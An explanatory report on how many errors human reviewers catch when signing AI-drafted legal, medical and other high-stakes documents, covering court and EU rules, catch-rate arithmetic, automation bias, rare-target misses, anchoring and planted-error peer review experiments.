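# How much human sign-off catches in AI-drafted high-stakes documents

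## What a human sign-off is and how its catch rate is measured

In a human sign-off, a named person reviews a document, approves it and takes responsibility for its content. Lawyers sign court filings, doctors sign clinical notes, engineers sign specifications and company officers sign reports to investors. The practice is much older than AI. It provides a last check before anyone relies on the document and identifies who is responsible if the document is wrong.

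Human review matters more when AI writes the draft, because the person signing it may see the sources only during review, if at all, while someone who writes a brief from scratch has usually worked with them already. Courts, regulators, hospitals and companies have still allowed AI to draft important documents, provided that a person reviews and approves the result. The protection this gives depends on the catch rate, which is the share of a draft's errors that a review finds and reports or corrects.

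### What the signature attests

The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) allows lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. It took effect on June 1, 2026 as Part 161 of the state's court rules (22 NYCRR). The order includes a model rule, binding only in courts that adopt it, under which the signer must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signature certifies both that this review took place and that the paper is free of fabrications. A lawyer who reviews a brief carefully but misses an invented case has therefore still certified something false about the paper.

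The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' association, gave national guidance in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to its central passage, quoted in James Bryan Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the "appropriate amount of independent verification or review" depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may verify less where earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

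Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly places a duty on whoever builds the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes helping those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article sets no catch rate. Its only numerical requirement is that two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. Inspectors may struggle to enforce it, since *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists effective oversight among the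 requirements that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily address.

The EU has gone further in defining what counts as a review for published text. Since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as such, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. In its guidelines on this duty, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking and cursory approval do not count. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off.

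These texts describe what a reviewer should do, but none gives a figure for how many errors a reviewer who follows them will find.

### One document, four errors

Suppose that an AI system drafts a two-page hospital policy on a blood-thinning drug, and that the chief pharmacist must approve it. (The policy and its errors are invented for illustration.) The draft has four faults:

- It gives the maximum daily dose as 20 mg, where the manufacturer's label gives 10 mg.
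- It cites a clinical trial that does not exist.
- It cites a real guideline for advice that the guideline does not contain.
- It leaves out the kidney test that patients need before the first dose.

The wrong dose, the fabricated trial and the misreported guideline are errors of commission, because the text contains something false or unsupported. The missing kidney test is an error of omission, because the text lacks something it should include. The pharmacist corrects the dose, marks a correct storage temperature as wrong, and signs. She caught one of the four errors, so her catch rate is 25%. The three errors still in the document after sign-off are escaped errors, and her mark against the storage temperature is a false alarm.

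Only someone who knows about all four faults can calculate the 25% catch rate. If a second expert audits the signed policy and finds the fabricated trial and the missing test but also overlooks the misreported guideline, the pharmacist's measured catch rate rises to one in three. Errors that nobody finds are left out of the calculation, which makes the reviewer's catch rate look higher than it is. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately adding errors, called planted errors, to a document. If a researcher had changed 10 mg to 20 mg before handing over the draft, nobody would dispute that the error was there to find.

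False alarms should be counted separately, since a reviewer who marked every line as wrong would have a perfect catch rate. Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson tested AI systems on legal briefs with injected citation errors. Williams reports that the system that caught the most errors found 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

### Checked, then recognised

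A reviewer can miss an error of commission in two quite different ways. The pharmacist never looked up the fabricated trial. She did open the guideline, skimmed it, and failed to notice that it did not support the policy. It helps to separate these:

catch rate = share of items checked × share of errors recognised once checked

"Checked" here means the reviewer compared the item with something outside the draft, such as the source, a database or the drug label. The formula leaves out errors that a reader spots from general knowledge. This omission hardly matters for fabricated citations, but it can matter a good deal for an absurd number.

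This example uses 100 fabricated citations spread over many documents. It assumes that a reviewer who looks one up recognises it as fake 95% of the time. Published measurements of this rate for human reviewers seem to be lacking, but 95% is a reasonable assumption because a search that returns nothing is hard to misread. The rate is below 100% because databases have gaps and some fakes closely resemble real works. The example also assumes that plain reading exposes only 2% of the fakes that nobody looks up. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how fabricated references combine real author names with plausible titles and well-known venues, so little on the page arouses suspicion.

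If the reviewer looks up 20 of the 100, she catches 19 of those and one or two of the other 80, or about 21% in all. With the same skill, she catches 95 if she looks up all 100.

To catch a misreported source, the reviewer has to open the work, find the right passage and judge whether it supports the claim. If she recognises half of the misreported sources she checks (again an assumption), checking 20 in 100 catches 10, and checking all of them catches only 50. A rule that makes lawyers look up every case would therefore help a great deal with invented cases but less with misdescribed ones. Similarly, the AI checkers that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested reliably found cases that did not exist, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content.

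The formula covers omissions only if "checked" means asking whether something required is missing. A pharmacist who knows that policies of this kind always mention kidney function may notice at once when one doesn't, and a checklist would help a pharmacist who doesn't know this. Williams therefore seems to go too far when he argues that omissions can be found only by redoing the work, and so cannot be caught by reviewing the output even in principle. He is surely right about unexpected omissions, such as a controlling court decision that the reviewer has never heard of.

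The best recent figures on how much reviewers check come from academic peer review. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience who were authors at two large computing conferences. Few said that they verify almost all citations to work they do not know. Asked what gets in the way, 88% named lack of time and 40% restricted access to the cited papers, both of which reduce the share checked. In addition, 63% had trouble finding the exact supporting statement and 43% were unfamiliar with the field, which would also make errors harder to recognize. Reviewers checked citations for methods more widely than background references, so the chance of a check varies within a single document. In a smaller survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said that they do not thoroughly check references.

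These habits are self-reported, and only about 3% of the researchers whom Fang and colleagues invited are in the sample. People who agree to answer 49 questions, many of them about citations, probably care more about citations than most researchers do, so the true coverage may well be lower. On the other hand, peer reviewers do not sign the papers they review, and one told Fang and colleagues that checking the literature was "primarily the author's responsibility". A lawyer who faces sanctions for citing an invented case has a stronger reason to look it up.

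### Errors that remain

The number of errors left in a signed document follows directly:

errors remaining = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate)

For the hospital policy, this gives 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3 remaining errors. If a draft specification has 20 errors and the reviewer catches 40% of them, 12 remain. The result is an average over many similar documents, so any particular one may have more or fewer errors left. It also assumes that the reviewer's corrections are right.

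Since catch rates differ so much by kind of error, it is safer to calculate the remaining errors separately for each kind. If a draft has 10 fabricated citations, 6 misreported sources and 4 omissions, and the reviewer's catch rates are 80%, 30% and 10% respectively, the signed document would still contain, on average, 2 fabrications, 4.2 misreported sources and 3.6 omissions, or just under 10 of the original 20 errors. Fabrications would fall from half of the errors to about a fifth. A second reviewer lowers the total again, but by less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

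### The missing number in New York's rules

The calculation needs a catch rate. Williams, who works at the Appellate Division of New York's Supreme Court and at the University at Buffalo, looked for one in the documents that govern AI use in the state's courts: rules, judicial policies, bar association reports, ethics guidance and training materials. He found that they require careful human review, but that no evidence exists on how often such review catches AI errors.

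These documents often recognise that measurements are missing. Lawyers' training materials tell them to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. Legal aid organisations are supposed to track their own error rates. The state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams found procedures instead of measurements, mostly written policies, small private pilots, training courses and further human review. In one Mississippi case he describes, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer filed hallucinated material anyway.

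Williams cites studies of older systems in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions incorrectly and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33%. These figures measure how often a tool errs before anyone reviews its work, not how many of those errors a reviewer catches. An office can't determine the catch rate from its own approval records either. Williams points out that if a supervisor accepts 95% of AI drafts unchanged, the tool may be reliable or the supervisor may be lenient.

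His conclusion covers legal work and is drawn from one state's documents and a short survey of research. He notes that researchers have spent decades measuring how often people catch automation's errors in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. He is more pessimistic about generated documents because each is a one-off, to which he argues statistical methods do not apply. That is a fair objection to quoting a single error rate for a tool, but a weaker one to measuring reviewers, because a researcher can give many people documents with the same planted errors and count how many they catch.

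### What each kind of study can show

Planted-error experiments measure the catch rate directly, and can measure it separately for each kind of error, because the researchers know which errors are there to find. The researchers can also count false alarms in the same session. The weakness of these experiments is a lack of realism. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones AI systems make, participants may read more closely because they know they are being tested, and no client or patient suffers if they are careless.

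Unlike experiments, records of real failures show which errors get past people whose licences and reputations are at stake, and what happened next. But they cannot give a catch rate, because a fake citation that a lawyer deletes before filing leaves no public trace. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions on AI-hallucinated material (more than 2,200 by mid-2026), states that the database does not cover all fake citations or all AI use in filings. Two thousand escaped errors could come from 2,500 errors in drafts and a catch rate of 20%, or from 200,000 errors and a catch rate of 99%.

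An audit of finished documents, such as a check of every reference in a set of published papers, shows how common the remaining errors are but not how many the reviewers removed. Because such errors are rare, the auditor's false alarms can outnumber them. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research at 17%. The researchers lowered this to about 0.14% after correcting how they extracted and classified citations. Xu and colleagues checked by hand the 2,530 citations that their software had flagged, which took 16 people about a month, and confirmed 739 as invalid.

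Trials of remedies compare reviewers who have help, such as a checklist or an automated citation checker, with reviewers who do not. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random and give everyone the same documents, the difference in catch rate is the effect of the help. The trial should also report false alarms, time spent, and the errors left in the text. A checklist that doubles the catch rate from 20% to 40% cuts the remaining errors by only a quarter, from 80 in 100 to 60.

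## Why reviewers miss errors in fluent, mostly correct drafts

An AI draft usually reads well and is mostly correct. There are four main explanations for why a competent reader might still miss its errors: the errors are rare, the reader trusts a machine that usually works, seeing the draft biases the reader's own judgement towards it, and omissions leave nothing on the page to question. Most of the evidence comes from X-ray images, flight simulators and audit forms, so it only partly applies to reviewing a brief or a policy.

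### Rare errors

People miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007).

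Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, fruit and other objects. Half of them could not take back an answer. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when 1 in 10 did, and 31% when 1 in 50 did. The others could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but had answered "absent" too quickly. Average response times were under three seconds. A lawyer can return to any page of a brief before signing it, so hasty keypresses like these should matter much less in legal review.

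Haste doesn't seem to be the only cause. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, keeping cancer at about 1% of cases. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

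This is the closest of these experiments to a real sign-off, because in the clinic the radiologists believed they were judging real patients. The comparison is imperfect because they knew the later session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that people can be expected to try harder with real patients than in a test, which would make the result more convincing.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large effect of rarity overall. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to give larger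 effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. People who sign documents rarely get such prompt feedback, which is another reason to expect a weaker effect in their work.

A reviewer who expects a clean draft might look up fewer citations and let an odd claim pass that she would have queried in a sloppier draft. Her attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded from an experiment with 60 people that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

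The rarity of each kind of error may matter as well as the total number of errors. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often corrects wrong dates may therefore still miss a kind of error she has almost never seen.

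All this suggests that a better drafting model could lower the reviewer's catch rate. It would not necessarily make the signed documents worse. Suppose that an older model gets 100 of every 1,000 statements wrong and a newer one gets 20 wrong, and borrow Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates for targets of that frequency:

- older model: 100 errors × 19% missed = 19 errors remaining
- newer model: 20 errors × 31% missed = about 6 errors remaining

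The catch rate falls from 81% to 69%, but the number of errors left after review falls by two thirds. The newer model would leave more errors behind only if the reviewer missed more than 95% of the errors it made. When errors are rarer, a better model should therefore be expected to help less than its own error rate implies, but to do harm only in extreme cases. Planted-error experiments also call for caution, because a reviewer who catches six of ten errors planted in two pages may do worse with a draft that has only one.

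Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare by giving them similar documents with different numbers of errors. The nearest evidence comes from simulated office email, where cyberattacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. That result may not apply to documents, because people accept or reject an email as a whole, whereas a reviewer has to find one wrong dose among many correct numbers.

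### Trust in a machine that usually works

People may also check less carefully because a machine has already done the job. Psychologists call it complacency when someone monitors a machine too loosely, and it overlaps with automation bias.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a simulated flight for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it had missed than people with the switching one. This comparison shows the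 effect of steady reliability, not whether people watch a good routine less closely than a poor one.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they did it very well, however reliable the routine was. A pharmacist who sets aside an hour to review a policy may therefore be much less prone to complacency than one who fits the review in between other duties. Even with her full attention on the policy, she would have to look up a cited trial to discover that it was fabricated.

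Rare errors can't be the only cause of complacency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so errors were not rare. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

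Trials with language models have had similar results, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians the researchers had put errors in three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given errors and 90.5% in the other group.

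NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Half of the altered group's cases also came with sound advice, so these averages probably understate the effect on someone who read a wrong recommendation. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the control group rather than bad advice misleading the altered group.

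Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did include a group without AI. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, with GPT-4's real errors left in. How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model depended on the format of its advice:

| Format of GPT-4's advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists matched |
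|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63–80% (for the first on the list) |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. A match doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the model, because a hard case can lead both to the same mistake. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format, so the table partly compares different cases. Still, the wide gap between a list and a single answer suggests that no one figure for automation bias will fit every tool. The advice was also useful overall, and radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

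None of these participants signed anything that would affect a patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, so real signatories may do better. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

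Prompts given at the moment of decision may help reviewers catch some of these errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Evidently, the physicians could catch some of the missed errors once they had a reason to look.

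### The draft as a starting point

A reader who starts from a draft may also judge differently from someone who starts from a blank page. Anchoring is the tendency for a first value or suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. The default effect, which is closely related, is the tendency to keep whatever a form already contains.

Auditors face this problem every year, because many firms give them forms prefilled with last year's assessment of the client's risks. In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* (2025), Bonner and Majors asked 111 junior auditors to rate 19 risks for a fictional client. Fourteen of the risks had changed since the previous year. Some auditors received forms prefilled with last year's ratings and evidence, while others received blank forms. Everyone could open last year's work in a separate file, so the two groups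 had the same information.

With no further guidance, auditors with prefilled forms moved an average of 7.39 of the 14 changed risks in the right direction, catching 53% of the outdated ratings. Auditors with blank forms moved 9.82, or 70%. Those with prefilled forms did better on the five unchanged risks, rating 4.57 correctly compared with 3.14 for those with blank forms.

Those figures weaken the case for having people write important documents from scratch. Suppose only 10 of 100 prefilled ratings are out of date and the auditors' accuracy on each kind of risk stays the same. About 5 outdated ratings would remain with prefilled forms, compared with 3 with blank forms. But prefilled forms would lead to only about 12 wrong ratings in total, compared with 36, because auditors with blank forms would make many new mistakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to blank forms, since an unchanged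 risk counted as correct only if the auditor chose exactly last year's number. Even so, a mostly correct draft can improve the final document while making its own errors harder to remove.

Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons auditors keep old ratings. A prefilled answer looks as if the firm approves of it, changing it takes effort, and people expect to regret wrongly changing an answer more than wrongly keeping it. Their data gave some support to the first two, but their measures of regret showed no effect. When they told auditors that the firm cared about the direction of each change and not the exact rating, the prefilled group's score on changed risks rose to 9.26 of 14, close to the blank-form group's score.

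The participants averaged little more than a year's experience, and the old ratings came from human colleagues. Reviewers might defer less to an AI draft than to their firm's own earlier work, or more if the firm chose the tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports anchoring, along with automation bias, among medical professionals who judged pathology images with AI advice. Those with more experience relied on the advice less, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to ignore it when it was right.

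### Missing material

The pharmacist can check the wrong dose in the hospital policy against the drug label, but the kidney test is missing, so there is nothing for her to check. Anchoring could make the omission even harder to notice if the draft's headings shape her idea of which topics the policy should cover.

If this reasoning is right, reviewers should catch a smaller share of omissions than of errors in what the draft says. The evidence for this is indirect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. But a pilot who misses a fault usually has an instrument that shows it, so the pilot has failed to check available information rather than to think of something missing. Some planted-error experiments with human reviewers, covered later, do not support the prediction.

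### Whether AI drafts are harder to check than human ones

Only some of these explanations are reasons to treat AI drafts differently from human ones. Rare errors are harder to catch whoever made them, so rarity would make each error in an AI draft harder to catch only if the draft contained fewer errors than a human one. Anchoring and the difficulty of spotting omissions apply to any draft the signatory did not write.

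Trust in the machine is the clearest reason to expect people to review AI drafts differently from human ones. People tend to give their own view more weight than someone else's advice, but *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which they accepted an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. A supervisor may also know which colleague is careless with figures and check that colleague's drafts more closely.

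Reviewers may also miss errors because the draft is fluent. Clumsy sentences in a human draft can warn the reader that its author was rushed or didn't know the subject well, but AI drafts seldom contain them. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The results of Spitzer and colleagues are mildly reassuring, since radiologists matched the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often when these came with full reasoning as when they came with almost none.

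There seems to be no published experiment that plants the same errors in human and AI drafts and compares how many of them reviewers catch. Researchers could test the effect of trust simply by giving everyone the same text and telling half the reviewers that a colleague wrote it. To measure the effect of fluency, they would need drafts that differ in style but contain identical errors.

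## Planted errors in manuscripts sent to peer reviewers

Medical journals usually send manuscripts to peer reviewers, researchers who assess the work and advise the editors on whether to publish it. In three experiments from the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers put serious errors into a manuscript, sent it to a journal's reviewers and counted how many each reviewer reported. On average, reviewers reported about a quarter to a third of the errors, depending on the experiment.

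### Nine major errors in each of three papers

The largest experiment took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials that compared ways of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each paper. Of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed, 609 agreed to take part. The reviewers received the papers one at a time, months apart, with the journal's standard guidance and a three-week deadline. They were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study.

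*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives results for the 607 reviewers in the trial. Two researchers counted the major errors that each review reported, without knowing who had written it. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%), so a typical review left about six unmentioned.

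The small rise is weak evidence that reviewers improved with practice. Two of the three groups received training after the first paper, and the errors may have been easier to spot in some papers than others. Weaker reviewers also tended to drop out. Those who completed only the first review found an average of 2.11 major errors in that paper, compared with 2.67 for those who went on to review another. If the people who declined to take part were weaker still, the average for all the journal's reviewers would be below 29%.

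Reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. In a randomised trial, chance is supposed to decide which group each participant joins. If staff can steer healthier patients into one group, a difference in results may have nothing to do with the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error. The other reviewers found fewer errors overall, and fewer than 40% of them reported this one.

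Schroter and colleagues warned editors in particular not to rely on reviewers to detect errors about a study's context, presumably why the trial was needed and how it relates to earlier research. That would make sense, because a reviewer who understands randomisation can recognise a biased procedure from its description, but needs to know the field to recognise a misleading account of earlier work.

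Reviewers also varied widely. Nearly a quarter found one major error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. The extra spread implies, very roughly, that individual reviewers' catch rates had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A reviewer one standard deviation below the average would catch about 13% of the major errors, and one a standard deviation above it would catch about 44%. An organisation that relies on a single signatory could therefore do much better or much worse than the average.

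### A day of training

The BMJ trial mainly tested reviewer training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group taught themselves from a posted package based on the same materials. A control group received no training. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

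| Group | Major errors found in the second paper | Major errors found in the third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 of 9 (24%) | 2.71 of 9 (30%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 of 9 (33%) | 3.18 of 9 (35%) |
| Self-taught | 3.14 of 9 (35%) | 3.37 of 9 (37%) |

On the second paper, trained reviewers reported about one more major error per review than untrained reviewers. That raised the catch rate by 9 to 11 percentage points but cut the number of unreported errors by only 12–15%, from about 6.9 to about 6. By the third paper, the advantage had shrunk to 0.5–0.7 of an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' starting scores and the number of comparisons.

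The researchers concluded that such short training has only a marginal effect and did not recommend it. That seems right as practical advice, but the table doesn't show that reviewers forgot what they had learned. Both trained groups scored slightly higher on the third paper than on the second. The gap closed because the untrained group improved more, perhaps through practice or because weaker reviewers had dropped out. Some of the benefit may have lasted, but the trial can't establish how much.

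The gain on the second paper may be a little too high. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some reviewers in the self-taught group never used the package and so did not return a second review, which would have left the more diligent members in the comparison. Reviewers' opinions of the training were a poor guide to its value. About four in five in each trained group expected their reviews to improve, but editors' ratings of the self-taught group's reviews rose by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

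### Signing a review

In an earlier experiment, published in JAMA in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested whether reviewers find more errors when they have to sign their reports. They inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, or about 25%. None commented on more than five, according to the trial's summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI in research, reports that 16% of the reviewers found none.

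The researchers asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to leave them unsigned. They also hid the authors' names from some reviewers in each group. Those who signed found an average of 1.7 weaknesses when the authors' names were hidden and 1.8 when they were not. Those who did not sign found 2.1 and 1.9. None of these differences was statistically significant. Martyn's chapter in *Peer Review in Health Sciences*, written as an imaginary conversation, cites at least three randomised trials that failed to show any advantage for signed reviews.

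The trial suggests that attaching a name to a review does little by itself, which is somewhat discouraging for sign-off. But signing a peer review only tells the authors who criticised them, which might lead some reviewers to soften their comments. It doesn't make the reviewer answerable for the paper, as sign-off would, so the trial leaves open whether liability has more effect.

One group in the trial received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. If people read much more closely when they know they are being tested, this group should have found fewer weaknesses than the groups that knew, but there was no significant difference. Each group returned only about 44 reviews on average, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The finding is still some evidence that the BMJ results, which came from reviewers who knew about the study, aren't badly inflated.

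Baxt and colleagues (1998) planted ten major errors in a manuscript and received 203 reviews. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the reviewers found about a third of the errors, and that 68% did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. The 68% figure is the most worrying in these experiments, because a reviewer could have caught that error by comparing two parts of the manuscript.

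No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested human peer reviewers with planted errors. Researchers now tend to plant errors to test AI systems instead. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), for example, tested them with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers.

### Errors noticed but not reported

All these experiments counted the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer may notice an error and leave it out of the report, so the measured catch rate depends on two things:

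share reported = share noticed × share of noticed errors that the reviewer reports

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who received the paper with eight weaknesses, and did not know it was part of an experiment. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled telling the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three and offering a fuller list. The editors never asked for it. She was sure that many other reviewers would likewise have written "a quick paragraph" and gone back to their day jobs. Because she listed only three flaws, she could have scored at most three out of eight, however many she had seen.

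This is a serious objection to using the results to measure how many errors reviewers notice. The BMJ reviewers reported about 30% of the errors, but they could have noticed 60% and reported half of those, or noticed only 30% and reported them all. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors in a paper to justify rejecting it.

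However, the BMJ results suggest that early stopping explains only part of the shortfall. Reviewers have most reason to stop early when they have already decided that a paper should be rejected, yet those who recommended rejection reported more errors than everyone else. This comparison is imperfect, since sharper reviewers probably both find more errors and reject more bad papers. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had every reason to mention a serious flaw, so that the authors could fix it or the editors could reconsider. More than 60% of them did not mention the biased randomisation, and it is hard to believe that many of those had noticed it.

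The time reviewers spent also counts against the idea that most of them dashed off a paragraph. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the BMJ trial took an average of 117 minutes per paper and untrained ones 109. To settle the matter, researchers would need a different experiment, in which they could ask reviewers to list every fault they noticed, however minor or redundant, or interview them afterwards about each planted error. This is easier with AI reviewers because they can leave a written log. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes errors that its system recorded in the log but omitted from the final review.

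A signatory has less reason than a peer reviewer not to mention an error she has noticed. If the chief pharmacist sees that a hospital policy gives the wrong dose, she will presumably correct it before she signs, and to that extent the peer review figures understate what a signatory would catch. The parallel with Greenhalgh is a busy supervisor who finds three bad citations, returns the draft with a note to check the others, and approves the next version without rereading all of it. How many errors are removed beyond those three depends on how well somebody else did the checking.

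### Right to reject, for only some of the reasons

The reviewers of the BMJ papers did fairly well if judged by their recommendations. Schroter and colleagues considered the papers so flawed that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they had found only 24% of the major errors on average. Among reviewers who had attended the workshop, 84% recommended rejection, as did 92% of those who had taught themselves.

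That is less surprising than it looks, because a reviewer needs only one or two serious errors to justify rejection. Suppose that a reviewer has a 24% chance of catching each error and that each catch is independent of the others. The chance of catching at least one error is:

- with nine major errors: 1 − 0.76⁹ = 92%
- with one major error: 24%

An AI draft that is mostly correct may contain only one or two major errors, which gives the reviewer far fewer chances to notice a problem. High rejection rates for papers full of mistakes therefore don't show that reviewers would catch the errors in such a draft.

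The BMJ trial also did not include a sound paper. Training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, which was right for every paper in the trial, but the trial didn't test whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good papers. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who did not know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection as those who did, even though both groups reported about as many weaknesses, so a recommendation evidently depends on more than the errors a reviewer finds.

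The value of rejecting a draft at sign-off also depends on what happens next. If the organisation abandons the draft, all of its errors go too, including those nobody noticed. More often, someone will correct the draft and send it back. Untrained BMJ reviewers caught an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, so a drafter who fixed only the errors one of them listed would typically leave nearly seven in the next version. Rejection helps far more if the drafter then rechecks the whole document.

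### How far the results apply to sign-off

Peer reviewers have weaker incentives than most signatories because they only advise an editor, usually without pay, and someone else decides whether to publish. The editor in Martyn's dialogue hopes that the journal's staff will catch serious flaws and notes that readers write in about those the staff miss. Signatories probably read more carefully because they bear more responsibility, but we can't estimate how much more carefully from these experiments.

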